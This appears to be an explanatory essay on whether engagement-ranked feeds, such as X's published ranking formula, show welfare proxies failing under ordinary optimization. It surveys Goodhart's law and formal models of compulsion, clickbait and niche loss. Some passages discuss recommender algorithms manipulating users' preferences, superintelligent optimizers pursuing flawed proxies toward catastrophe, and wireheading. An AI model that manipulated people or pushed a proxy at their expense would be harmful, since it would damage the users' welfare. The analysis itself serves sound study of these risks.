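# Do engagement-driven recommender systems show that welfare proxies fail under ordinary optimization?

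## Engagement ranking, welfare proxies and the claim under test

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a particular person will see from a stock too large to look through. On social media, it determines which posts appear in the feed and in what order. Most large platforms rank by engagement, which means measured behaviour such as clicks, replies, watch time and session length. Engagement is easy to log, but it is much harder to find out whether an hour on the feed did the user any good, so engagement ends up serving as a proxy for the user's welfare.

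That substitution has made feeds a favourite example in arguments about artificial intelligence. These arguments concern what happens to people when a capable system gets better at raising a number that usually tracks what they value. Some writers on AI risk think feeds have already shown that such a proxy fails under modest, ordinary commercial pressure. Others reply that a feed people complain about is far from a catastrophe, which would take a kind of optimization no company can apply.

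### How a platform builds a feed

The earliest recommenders asked users for ratings. GroupLens, which sorted posts on the discussion network Usenet in the mid-1990s, let readers rate a post with a single keystroke, and Netflix later used stars. Few users would rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to behavior such as clicks and purchases. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop of researchers, journalists and platform staff, describes this history and the scoring formula that resulted, which weights each kind of interaction by how strongly designers think it indicates value.

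X, formerly Twitter, publishes its formula, which makes its "For You" feed the easiest one to analyse. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* describes the January 2026 version, which already multiplied each predicted action by a weight and added up the results. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* on a Russian security-news site, reported that the release of 13 August 2026 supplied the working weights and the production code. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X keeps private the systems that use the language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that spammers cannot study them.

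When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A component named Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix and SimClusters search for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Phoenix also contains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which then estimates about sixty quantities for each candidate post. These include how likely the viewer is to like the post, reply, copy the link, follow or mute the author, or report the post, and how many seconds the viewer will spend looking at it. Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used ten kinds of engagement, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

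The software then multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Antipov lists these weights from the August release:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Open an outside link | 0.2 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
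| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights in this table multiply the chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. Many people misread the table when it came out, because dividing 234 by 0.5 seems to show that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code on 14 August to explain how the weights work. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so with a small weight it would never affect the score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through whose author traced the repository with the help of an AI model, gives the same interpretation of the weights.

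For example, suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a landscape photo, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of tapping "not interested". For a quarrel about parking, the chances are 4%, 4% and 0.2%. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.043, or about 0.057. The quarrel scores 0.02 + 0.20 − 0.086, or about 0.134, so it ranks first. It would stay first until its chance of a "not interested" tap reached nearly 0.4%. Now suppose the photo is an original post from a friend, and the two follow each other. A setting in the configuration file adds 15 to the reply weight for such posts, so a reply to the photo counts 20 instead of 5. With the same probabilities, the photo's score rises to about 0.207 and it ranks above the quarrel.

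X then adjusts the sorted list in several ways. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. One post by a little-known author can move up to around fifteenth place, and a further step spreads similar posts apart. X selects 50 posts and shows the user 35, using the extras to replace posts that a separate visibility check removes. Some of these adjustments slightly reduce predicted engagement. Antipov describes the spreading step as deliberately giving up some score for variety.

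All of that happens within one request, while a slower process changes the formula itself. In an A/B test, a company gives a random share of users a changed ranking and compares them with users who keep the old one. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use such tests to find the rankings that keep users coming back. They also note that in randomized experiments at Twitter, engagement-based ranking raised the time people spent on the platform compared with a chronological feed. So there are two loops of optimization, one that sorts posts for a viewer and one that selects among ways of sorting. The slower loop can select a change because it raises the engagement totals, even if nobody in the company has worked out why it does.

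The weights change over time. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of each release, by around the start of December 2026 the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. Mick presents the latest step as a heavier penalty. It is heavier than the week before, but measured in likes the penalty has shrunk since August, from about 86 to about 79. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reported plans for new models that predict viewing time and whether a reader will finish a post. X has not said how much those models will count. When Musk announced them, he also claimed that the seconds users spend active on X were growing exponentially, which nobody outside the company has verified. His choice of figure suggests that the company watches total active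 time.

### Welfare and what stands in for it

Welfare means how well a person's life goes. Philosophers disagree about whether that consists in pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or having goods such as friendship and knowledge that make a life better whatever the person feels about them. No study of social media settles this. Researchers instead measure mood, answers to survey questions, choices made after reflection, or the sum of money for which someone would give up an app. A welfare proxy is any measurable quantity used in place of welfare because welfare is hard to observe, so both engagement and the researchers' own measures are proxies. Proxies can conflict, as when a person reports a worse mood after an evening of scrolling but would still refuse twenty dollars to stop.

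The two families of welfare proxy that matter most here are revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences, which are what they say they want when asked. Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences. If a user lingers on a post, the system treats that as a sign that she wanted it. Early news recommenders took a click on a headline to mean that the article was valuable to the reader, but clickbait, as Partnership on AI puts it, "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks." A ranking formula can also reward both following an account and pausing over a photograph of a car crash, although pausing is much less deliberate.

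One alternative to relying on engagement is to ask users what they want to see. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. On a working platform, such data is scarce because people do not open an app to fill in surveys, and those who answer differ from those who don't. Staff at the 2020 workshop said that only one or two percent of their users ever adjust a control. *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (Meta, 2026) announces tools that let Facebook users type what they want to see more or less of, with recommendations that change in the same session. If only one or two percent of users adopt these tools, the default ranking will still decide most of what most people see, and Meta's announcement gives no evidence that more will use them.

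Real feeds therefore mix the two kinds of evidence. Tapping "not interested" is close to stating a preference, and X's formula gives it a heavy weight. In its analysis of Twitter's 2023 formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute considered the large weight on negative feedback a good thing because it lets users teach the system what they don't want. Facebook asks users whether a post was "worth your time", YouTube asks about satisfaction, and X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey. A platform can train a model to predict survey answers and add the prediction to the weighted sum. A pure engagement maximizer is hard to find in practice, which matters when using feeds to test what pure maximization does.

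### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The common version of Goodhart's law is that a measure loses its link to the goal once it is optimized. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. It considers a decision-maker who cannot directly observe a goal G, and so selects only states of the world in which an observable proxy M exceeds some threshold, hoping that G will be high too.

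*Regressional* failure requires only an imperfect measure. If the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise, selecting for high M partly selects for noise. Suppose a platform ranks posts by how long people look at them. People may look at a post for a long time because it interests them, or because the doorbell rang while it was on the screen, so posts with interrupted views will be overrepresented at the top of the ranking. If interest and noise follow bell curves with the same spread and an average of zero, a post that scores 10 on the proxy is worth 5 on average, while a post that scores 4 is worth 2. In this simple model, picking the highest score is still the best policy, and stronger selection continues to produce better posts on average, although their value is lower than their scores.

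*Extremal* failure occurs when optimization pushes a proxy outside the range where its relation to the goal has been observed. Over the usual range, longer sessions may well indicate a more satisfied user, since someone who stays for twenty minutes probably found more to like than someone who left after two. But that relation is weak evidence about a nine-hour session, which happens under different circumstances. Either the relation was a simplification that fit the usual range, or different causes operate beyond it.

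In *causal* failure, an intervention raises the measure without advancing the goal. For example, enjoyment is one reason people watch a lot of a video service. When the service turns on autoplay, so that the next video starts by itself, watch time goes up without any increase in enjoyment.

*Adversarial* failure requires other people with their own aims. Once users learn that predicted replies increase a post's reach, some write posts designed to draw replies. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story, possibly a legend, that a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras. Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply and, according to X, gives those posts no credit for predicted replies. The public code omits the final switch for this rule, so he cannot confirm that it is live.

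The four often occur together, as they do with angry replies. 404 Media, a technology news site, quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who called the reply predictor the largest contributor to the ragebait that users saw. A reply can express interest or anger, so it is a noisy measure, and people who notice that angry replies get their posts shown more will provoke more of them. Bier's account is an insider's statement without supporting data. He also described the remedy as a 15-fold boost for replies to friends' posts, but the published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which is a fourfold increase.

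Of the four mechanisms, only the extremal one requires extreme scores. Noise is present from the start, and inventing autoplay or reply-bait takes no great intelligence. Ordinary optimization can therefore clearly do some damage, though how much is disputed.

### The claim under test

The claim is that degenerate outcomes require superhuman optimization. An outcome is degenerate when the proxy is near its maximum and almost nothing of what it stood for is left. Optimization strength is how far a process narrows the possible outcomes toward high scores. One can measure it in bits, with each bit halving the set of possible outcomes. Superhuman optimization would narrow that set much further than any company can with its engineers, data and A/B tests. Defenders of the claim can accept every complaint about today's feeds but deny that these problems are early signs of a catastrophe. Their opponents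 hold that the feeds are already moving toward degenerate outcomes under optimization that counts as weak.

The answer bears on a dispute about AI systems that would care about people only slightly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a superintelligent AI built with present methods to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks it plausible that such a system would care very slightly about the preferences of weaker beings, which might be enough, since sparing humanity would take only a tiny part of its resources. They debated this in the comments under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Soares answered that people are not kind in that way. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same five dollars could raise the fish into something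 he valued more. An AI with a similar tendency would pursue its own idea of our good. If that idea were pleasure, the extreme would be wireheading, the direct stimulation of pleasure in the brain with the rest of life dropped as unnecessary. A defender of Christiano's view can reply that an AI need not push a slight concern that far. Recommender feeds are relevant because they are one of the few cases where companies have optimized for a rough idea of what people want, at scale, for years.

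Arguments based on recommender feeds tend to conflate three results. The mildest is a *shortfall*, in which welfare is lower than it would be under another available ranking. Suppose a user's welfare, on some agreed scale, is 5 with a chronological feed, 6 with engagement ranking, and 8 with a feed ranked by her own considered answers. Engagement ranking leaves her 2 points below the best available feed, but still better off than with the unoptimized chronological feed.

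A *decline* is worse, because further optimization of the proxy lowers welfare. The company improves its predictions, she spends more time on the feed, and her welfare drops from 6 to 4. The *degenerate outcome* is the extreme case, in which she is online for nearly every waking hour and gets almost nothing from it.

A shortfall, a decline and a degenerate outcome each require different evidence. One comparison between two rankings can establish a shortfall. Establishing a decline requires comparing at least two strengths of the same optimization, and researchers can seldom vary that strength. A chronological feed can serve as a rough baseline without optimization, but it usually leaves out posts by strangers as well, so it differs from the engagement feed in more than strength. Establishing a degenerate outcome would require seeing the proxy close to its ceiling and welfare nearly gone,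 so a small average fall in mood is not evidence of one. An argument that goes from users who say they would prefer a different feed to a wireheaded humanity needs one reason to infer a decline from a shortfall and another to infer a degenerate outcome from a decline. Equally, the absence of degenerate feeds does not rule out a steady decline that nobody has followed to its end. What findings on outrage, compulsive use and "time well spent" reforms imply for a far stronger optimizer depends on which of the three they show.

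## The view that ordinary optimization is enough to ruin a welfare proxy

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known argument for this view in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He concedes that the algorithms behind social media feeds "aren't particularly intelligent" (reprinted in Murray, *Algorithms That Change Us*), but argues that they can still do great harm because they directly influence billions of people.

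Russell considers an algorithm that maximizes click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items in front of her. He thinks changing what she likes until her clicks are easy to predict works better than supplying more of what she already likes. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he says, so the algorithm can increase click-through by moving people toward the extremes, even if nobody intends it. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO among the consequences of what he calls "a few lines of code," in a passage that *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes at length. He then asks the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

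### Changing the user

Whether an algorithm would learn to do this depends on how far ahead its reward counts clicks. Suppose a user with mixed tastes clicks on 30% of the posts an algorithm picks for her, but would click on 60% if politics became her one consuming interest. Changing her tastes this way takes 200 posts, of which she clicks on only 10%. Over 1,000 posts, she would click 300 times if her tastes stayed the same and 500 times if they changed (20 clicks on the first 200 posts and 480 on the other 800). Maximizing the total would therefore favor changing her tastes, but an algorithm that maximizes the chance of the next click would never show her the first of those 200 posts.

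X's published formula looks much more like the second algorithm, because it has no term for how her tastes will change. The slower loop of A/B tests could still favour conversion without anyone planning it, but only if a test ran long enough for tastes to change.

The forum post's author accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences but doubts that current ones do. The author argues that making a person more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be lost in noise and small next to the gain from showing her what she already likes. The author also distinguishes changing preferences from supplying information. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel and she watches the next ten videos, her behaviour has become more predictable, but her preferences may be the same. A commenter in the same thread notes that Facebook has experimented with using deep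 reinforcement learning, which can credit an action with later rewards, to decide which notifications to send, but adds that a short-sighted method might have worked as well.

Russell has repeated the argument several times, with varying confidence. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, which the New Statesman (2021) reviewed, he said that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable". In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2022), he emphasized repetition, saying that hundreds of small nudges a day can substantially change a person's beliefs and preferences. His opening statement at a US Senate hearing in July 2023, *AI Regulation*, states as fact that companies trained algorithms to maximize clicks and that the algorithms learned to do so by manipulating people. His longer submission to the hearing, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), claims only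 that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" this. It relies on common sense for the link between extreme views and predictability, and says that the secrecy of social media companies makes large-scale tests impossible.

The study Russell cites there is *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, which he wrote with Carroll, Dragan and others. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, announced that it revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate their users. Russell's own description of the evidence is more reliable, and by his account nobody had yet found a commercial feed doing this. The harms he lists are also mostly political. A user could become politically extreme and help damage her country's politics while enjoying her time on the feed, so confirming his claim would not settle whether the feed had made her worse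 off.

### A platform that means well

A stronger argument for this view does not assume that users' preferences change, that the algorithm plans or that the platform is greedy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a platform whose only aim is its users' welfare. Its one limitation is that it must infer what users want from what they do.

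They compare it to the host of a party who kindly refills a guest's bowl of potato chips when she finishes it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether she loves chips or was eating them because they were within reach and hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

The user in the model has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which cares about the session as a whole. Kleinberg and colleagues take the reflective self's judgment as the measure of welfare. The user goes through a stream of items one at a time, and four quantities determine how it goes for her:

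- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could be doing elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her reflective interest continues.
- p is the chance, after each item, that the impulsive self carries on to the next one before she can consider leaving. The paper calls this "moreishness".

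A session then has two parts. During the first, the reflective self wants to be there. Her interest survives each item with probability q, so this part lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each item leaves her better off by v − W. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only once the impulsive self lets go. The second part lasts p/(1−p) items on average. Those items are worth nothing to her, and each one costs her W. Adding the two parts gives

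expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and she anticipates the second part. If expected welfare is negative, she stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. If she has no impulsive self, she watches ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a welfare of 5. Now suppose the platform makes its content more compulsive and changes nothing else about it.

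| p | Items she wants | Items she would rather skip | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | (stays away) | (stays away) | 0 | 0 |

Sessions are longest at p = 5/6, where the user gets nothing out of the visit. Proposition 3.1 of the paper shows that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. As long as her welfare is above zero, the platform can raise p a little, and she will stay longer and still come back. Once her welfare would fall below zero, she stops visiting and engagement drops to nothing. Engagement is therefore highest exactly where she is indifferent between opening the app and leaving it closed. The platform finds it baffling when she quits, because each earlier change lengthened her sessions.

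Very little optimization is needed to remove most of the user's welfare. Welfare starts to fall with the first increase in p, so the damage begins before p reaches an unusual range. A team that tried a hundred evenly spaced values of p, from 0 to 0.99, and kept the one with the longest sessions would settle on 0.83. That choice takes less than seven bits of selection. It would reduce the user's welfare from 5 to about 0.12, while making her sessions only about 50% longer.

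A welfare of zero means the user is exactly as well off as if the app did not exist. She got 15 units of value from the ten items she wanted, but gave up 15 units of other activity over fifteen items. This outcome is degenerate if engagement was a proxy for what the app adds to her life, since the app now adds nothing. If engagement was a proxy for how well her life goes, she has lost only the benefit of one app.

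The platform may raise p unintentionally. Autoplay raises it by starting the next video before the reflective self can decide. Offering more options can also raise it. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to sites that show several thumbnails, each with its own chance of tempting the impulsive self. If that chance is 20% for each one, at least one of five thumbnails will tempt it 67% of the time. More options also let the reflective self choose better, so the best menu for the user has an intermediate size, and a test based on engagement will tend to select one that is too large. However, the paper also constructs a case where the test selects one that is too small.

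### Why session data cannot tell better from more compulsive

Suppose a change to the ranking lengthens the average session from 10 items to 11. The change may have raised p from 0 to 0.5, in which case welfare fell from 5 to 4. Or it may have brought in better material that held the user's reflective interest for one more item, in which case welfare rose from 5 to 5.5. If sessions lengthen to 14 items instead, welfare is 1 in the first case and 7 in the second, but the company sees the same session length in both.

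In this model, the company can't work out the answer from the full spread of session lengths either, because the chances p and q affect session length in the same way, and swapping them changes nothing the company can log. If content is worth 6 an item and W is still 1, a user with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5 wants ten items, watches eleven and gets a welfare of 49. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.9, she wants two items, still watches eleven and gets a welfare of 1.

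The formula for session length doesn't contain v. If every item rose in value from 1.5 to 2, the user's welfare in the first example would double from 5 to 10, but she would still watch ten items. A company that judged its work by session length would see no reason to make this improvement.

Longer sessions can lower welfare even when the user isn't impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the longest sessions and the highest welfare come from different content, there are two possible reasons. The content with the longest sessions may be more compulsive, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving her less per item, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If p is zero, so that the user never loses control of herself, replacing ten items worth 1.5 each with twenty worth 1.2 each doubles the session and lowers welfare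 from 5 to 4.

Surveys can help if the company uses them to check whether the *changes* that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction, which takes answers from both arms of an A/B test. Checking whether people report being happier after longer sessions is less useful. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when q exceeds p and v is more than twice W, longer sessions are better on average, however much unwanted viewing they contain. With v = 2.5, q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, for example, the survey would look reassuring at a welfare of 11, yet removing the compulsion would raise welfare to 15. Sessions are often long because the user found a lot to like that day, and this hides the harm from the items she didn't want.

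### When engagement and welfare first rise together

In the first example, content became more compulsive without becoming better. Often content becomes more compulsive and better together, because a funnier video is both harder to leave and more fun. Suppose each item's value rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, with W and q as before.

| p | Value per item | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
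| 0 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.82 | 14 | 4.2 |
| 0.896 | 1.86 | 18.6 | 0 |

The user's welfare rises at first, peaks when sessions reach 11 items, returns to its starting level at 13, and falls to zero at about 18.6. This matches Proposition 3.2, in which welfare is highest somewhere in the middle of the range and the engagement maximum still leaves the user with zero. The proof requires value to improve fast enough as content becomes more compulsive, which here means at a rate above W(1−q) = 0.1. At a slower rate, welfare falls from the start, as in the first example.

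A company in this position could check its proxy honestly and correctly find that longer sessions went with happier users. Its session data would not show when user welfare had peaked. This is the paper's most worrying result for anyone who trusts a proxy because of its track record. But defenders of today's feeds can point out that the location of the peak depends on quantities the paper doesn't estimate for any platform, and that if companies haven't reached it, more engagement still benefits their users.

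Kleinberg and colleagues say that engagement is sometimes a good guide to welfare. If no available content is very compulsive and all of it is worth about the same per item, maximizing session length comes close to maximizing welfare. With v near 1.5 for everything and p never above 0.1, the user can lose at most about 0.17, which is small compared with a welfare of 5. The theorem doesn't establish whether a given feed meets these conditions, because that depends on the feed's content.

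These theorems are about an invented user, and the results depend on some of her traits. By assumption, her reflective self is right about her welfare. Someone who thinks idle amusement is worth something would assign some value to the items in the second part of the session, which would make the losses smaller. The invented user also forecasts her own behaviour correctly, which is why her welfare never drops below zero. But a user who believes p is 0.5 when it is 0.9 expects to gain 4 from opening the app and loses 4 instead. She might stay away once she noticed, but she would already have lost welfare.

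The model also assumes that the user forms no habits and that her tastes stay the same. Kleinberg and colleagues identify habit formation as a gap for later work. Russell's worry also concerns how users change, so his argument and theirs could both be true, and the harms they describe could add up. However, the platform in the model knows far less than a real one. In the basic model it measures only time spent, whereas X's formula also accounts for likely displeasure. A company with better signals might avoid much of the loss that the model predicts for a platform relying on time alone.

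### Missing what a few people would love

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) find a large welfare loss even for users without self-control problems. Their platform shows a user two items at a time, and she takes the one she likes better or neither. Engagement is the rate at which she takes an item. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few users and −1 to the rest, averaging zero across all users. For example, if one user in a thousand is a fan of a niche item, it is worth 999 to her. These values also vary somewhat at random from visit to visit.

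A user who is shown two popular items takes one about 84% of the time. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, the figure drops to about 76% for an ordinary user and rises to practically 100% for a fan. Finding a fan can therefore add at most 16 percentage points to her engagement, although it makes her hundreds of times better off on the paper's scale, because a click records that she wanted something but not how much. When fans are rare enough, the policy with the highest engagement is never to show anyone a niche item, so the platform never finds out who the fans are.

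Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing one item of each kind and drops the niche item once a user's choices suggest she isn't a fan. For a platform that discounts each future visit by 1%, the second policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. For a platform that values only the present visit, it would lower engagement by 10.6% and raise average utility by 29.3%.

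The size of that gain depends heavily on the assumption that a niche item is worth more to each fan the fewer fans it has. Under this assumption, one delighted user can outweigh a thousand mildly annoyed ones when utilities are added up. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with other distributions of value, in which the platform didn't know the values in advance, and found a similar pattern in many of them. Even taken at face value, the result shows that welfare was lower than it could have been, not that it fell. It suggests that a platform could sometimes raise welfare a lot by giving up very little engagement, although a platform that looks only at engagement has no reason to do so.

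### Creators who write for the ranking

Both models so far take the supply of posts as given. On a real platform people write posts in order to rank well, and Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study what they will write. Two or more creators each make one post and choose how much quality to put into it and how many tricks, such as a sensational headline or an insult. Quality is expensive, and tricks are cheap or free. In the simplest version,

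engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = baseline + quality − tricks/tolerance

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

The baseline is what a post is worth to the user when its author has made no effort. Tolerance is how well the user puts up with tricks, and γ, which is less than 1, is the effort a trick takes relative to quality. The platform shows the post with the highest engagement among those the user would accept, which are those that give her a utility of at least zero. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows the post, and the effort is subtracted whether it does or not.

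Let the baseline and the tolerance both be 1, let tricks be free, and let there be two creators. A creator whose post has quality 0.5 can add 1.5 units of tricks before the user would turn it down. If she adds fewer, a rival whose post has the same quality will beat her by adding the full 1.5. So both go up to the limit, and the user's utility is zero. If the platform picks posts at random instead, neither quality nor tricks improve a creator's chances. Creators then put in no effort, and the user is better off because she gets plain posts with a utility of 1.

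In this example, posts under engagement ranking have an average quality of two-thirds, the same as if the platform could observe quality and rank by it directly. With quality ranking, the user would keep the benefit of that quality and have a utility of about 1.67. But when the platform ranks by engagement, creators add tricks that cancel out all of that benefit, because a user will tolerate more annoyance from a better post before leaving.

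The general result, Theorem 9, is that engagement ranking always leaves users worse off than random recommendations if all users have the same tolerance for tricks and the baseline is positive. If the baseline is zero or negative, both leave users with exactly zero welfare. The theorem compares outcomes after creators have adapted to each rule. A platform that switched to random recommendations would at first still be serving posts written for engagement ranking, with the same tricks.

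With two kinds of user, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random recommendations. Immorlica and colleagues build cases of each, with two creators. The cases where it does better require the two kinds of user to have fairly similar tolerances, and the cases where it does worse require their tolerances to be far apart. A plausible reason is that when tolerances are close, a creator who wants both audiences has to limit the tricks in a post to keep the less tolerant one, so the more tolerant users get fewer tricks than they would have put up with. When tolerances are far apart, each creator aims at one audience and uses as many tricks as it will tolerate. These cases use a version of the utility function borrowed from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and they don't arise in the simple version above. Real users differ a great deal in what they will tolerate, so real feeds could be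 worse than random, but these cases don't show that they are.

Two further results are counterintuitive. When all users are alike, making tricks take more effort lowers the quality of what users read, because creators still need tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing a ranking formula, which makes it easier to game, might improve quality. That supports X's releases, though better quality doesn't guarantee higher welfare here. When users differ enough, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would.

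This model also complicates the distinction between weak and strong optimization. With two creators, the platform chooses one of two posts, which is a single bit of selection, and the creators do the rest of the optimization. Measuring optimization strength by how hard a company's software searches leaves out the many people outside the company who are searching for posts that score well.

The model's assumptions limit how far its results apply to real platforms. Its users can judge a post before they read it, whereas clickbait works because real users can't. Relaxing that assumption could push welfare below zero. The model also assumes that creators know how users feel about tricks, and that each creator makes a single post and has no reputation to protect. It therefore omits the reason a writer who expects the same readers next week has to use fewer tricks.

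Immorlica and colleagues tested one prediction against data, that posts with more tricks should also have higher quality. They used survey responses from 1,730 Twitter users collected by Milli and colleagues, measuring tricks by the anger readers saw in a tweet and quality by its number of likes. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was indistinguishable from zero. This evidence is weak, and it is also hard to interpret because a like is itself a form of engagement. Angry tweets could get more likes because anger attracts them, even if the tweets are no better. Tests that ask users what they want avoid this problem. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports field evidence from X that a ranking can treat outrage as a sign of interest.

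## The view that degenerate outcomes need extreme optimization

Someone could accept all of these models and still doubt that a feed will ever come near a degenerate outcome, because that would take far more optimization than any company can apply. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) defend a general version of this position for AI agents in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, arguing that catastrophe comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence."

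Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls it, the robot falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random score would instead rearrange the world into whatever state scored highest, which might look nothing like the world we know. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two cases. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed score for outcomes ends up below the threshold, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, an agent with the right limits on its capability does valuable work with the same flawed score.

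The paper formalizes the idea that the same proxy can be useful under weak optimization and ruinous under strong optimization. It doesn't discuss feeds, and a company couldn't use its argument to work out how much capability is too much.

### A noisy proxy that keeps helping

Suppose a platform picks the most engaging of 1,000 possible rankings, and engagement and welfare are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. Each then follows a bell curve, and a ranking one standard deviation above average on engagement is, on average, half a standard deviation above average on welfare.

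| Rankings compared | Bits of selection | Winner's engagement | Winner's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations above the average ranking. Someone who could measure welfare directly would expect to find a ranking at 3.2 among the same thousand, so the platform falls 1.6 short. It also has about a 3% chance of picking a ranking that is worse than average. But harder selection always raises expected welfare, by half as much as it raises engagement.

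Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. As selection gets stronger, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options shrinks toward zero, but the goal keeps rising. In the example above, the correlation among the top one in a thousand rankings is only about 0.15. An analyst who studied only those rankings might conclude that engagement is almost unrelated to welfare, even though selecting for engagement made them much better than average.

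### The edge of what is possible

The benign case assumes that bell curves continue forever, but real quantities have limits. A user has only 24 hours in a day, for example. To see what a limit does, keep the same two quantities and the same correlation, but allow only combinations for which

proxy² + goal² < 25

On a graph, these points fill a circle of radius 5. Now draw points at random and keep the one with the highest proxy.

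| Proxy score | Draws needed to find one point above it | Highest possible goal | Average goal at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 750 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | about 44,000 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 4.9 | about 200 million | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4.99 | about 20 billion | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At first, more draws improve both quantities, as in the benign case. After about 44,000 draws, the limit starts to matter more than the correlation, because the points with the highest proxy scores all lie near the rightmost tip of the circle, where the goal is zero. Nobody looking at an ordinary sample would notice this, because so few points lie near the tip that they hardly affect the correlation.

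The goal's average value here is zero, so the search ends up no better than picking a point at random. If zero instead means that nothing of value is left, the outcome is degenerate. Either way, the decline starts at about 15 bits of selection and is almost complete at 34.

Yudkowsky calls this pattern *edge instantiation*. The highest-scoring option tends to lie at an extreme of what is possible, and an optimizer that can search more widely gets closer to that extreme. He calls a related effect *Goodhart's curse*, in which selection favors options that the proxy overrates. A stronger optimizer finds more of these options, including some its designers never imagined, so a proxy that worked well for a weak optimizer can fail for a strong one.

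### Why the size of rare errors matters

A reversal can also occur without the circle. If the proxy is welfare plus an error independent of welfare, the result of hard selection depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare in each.

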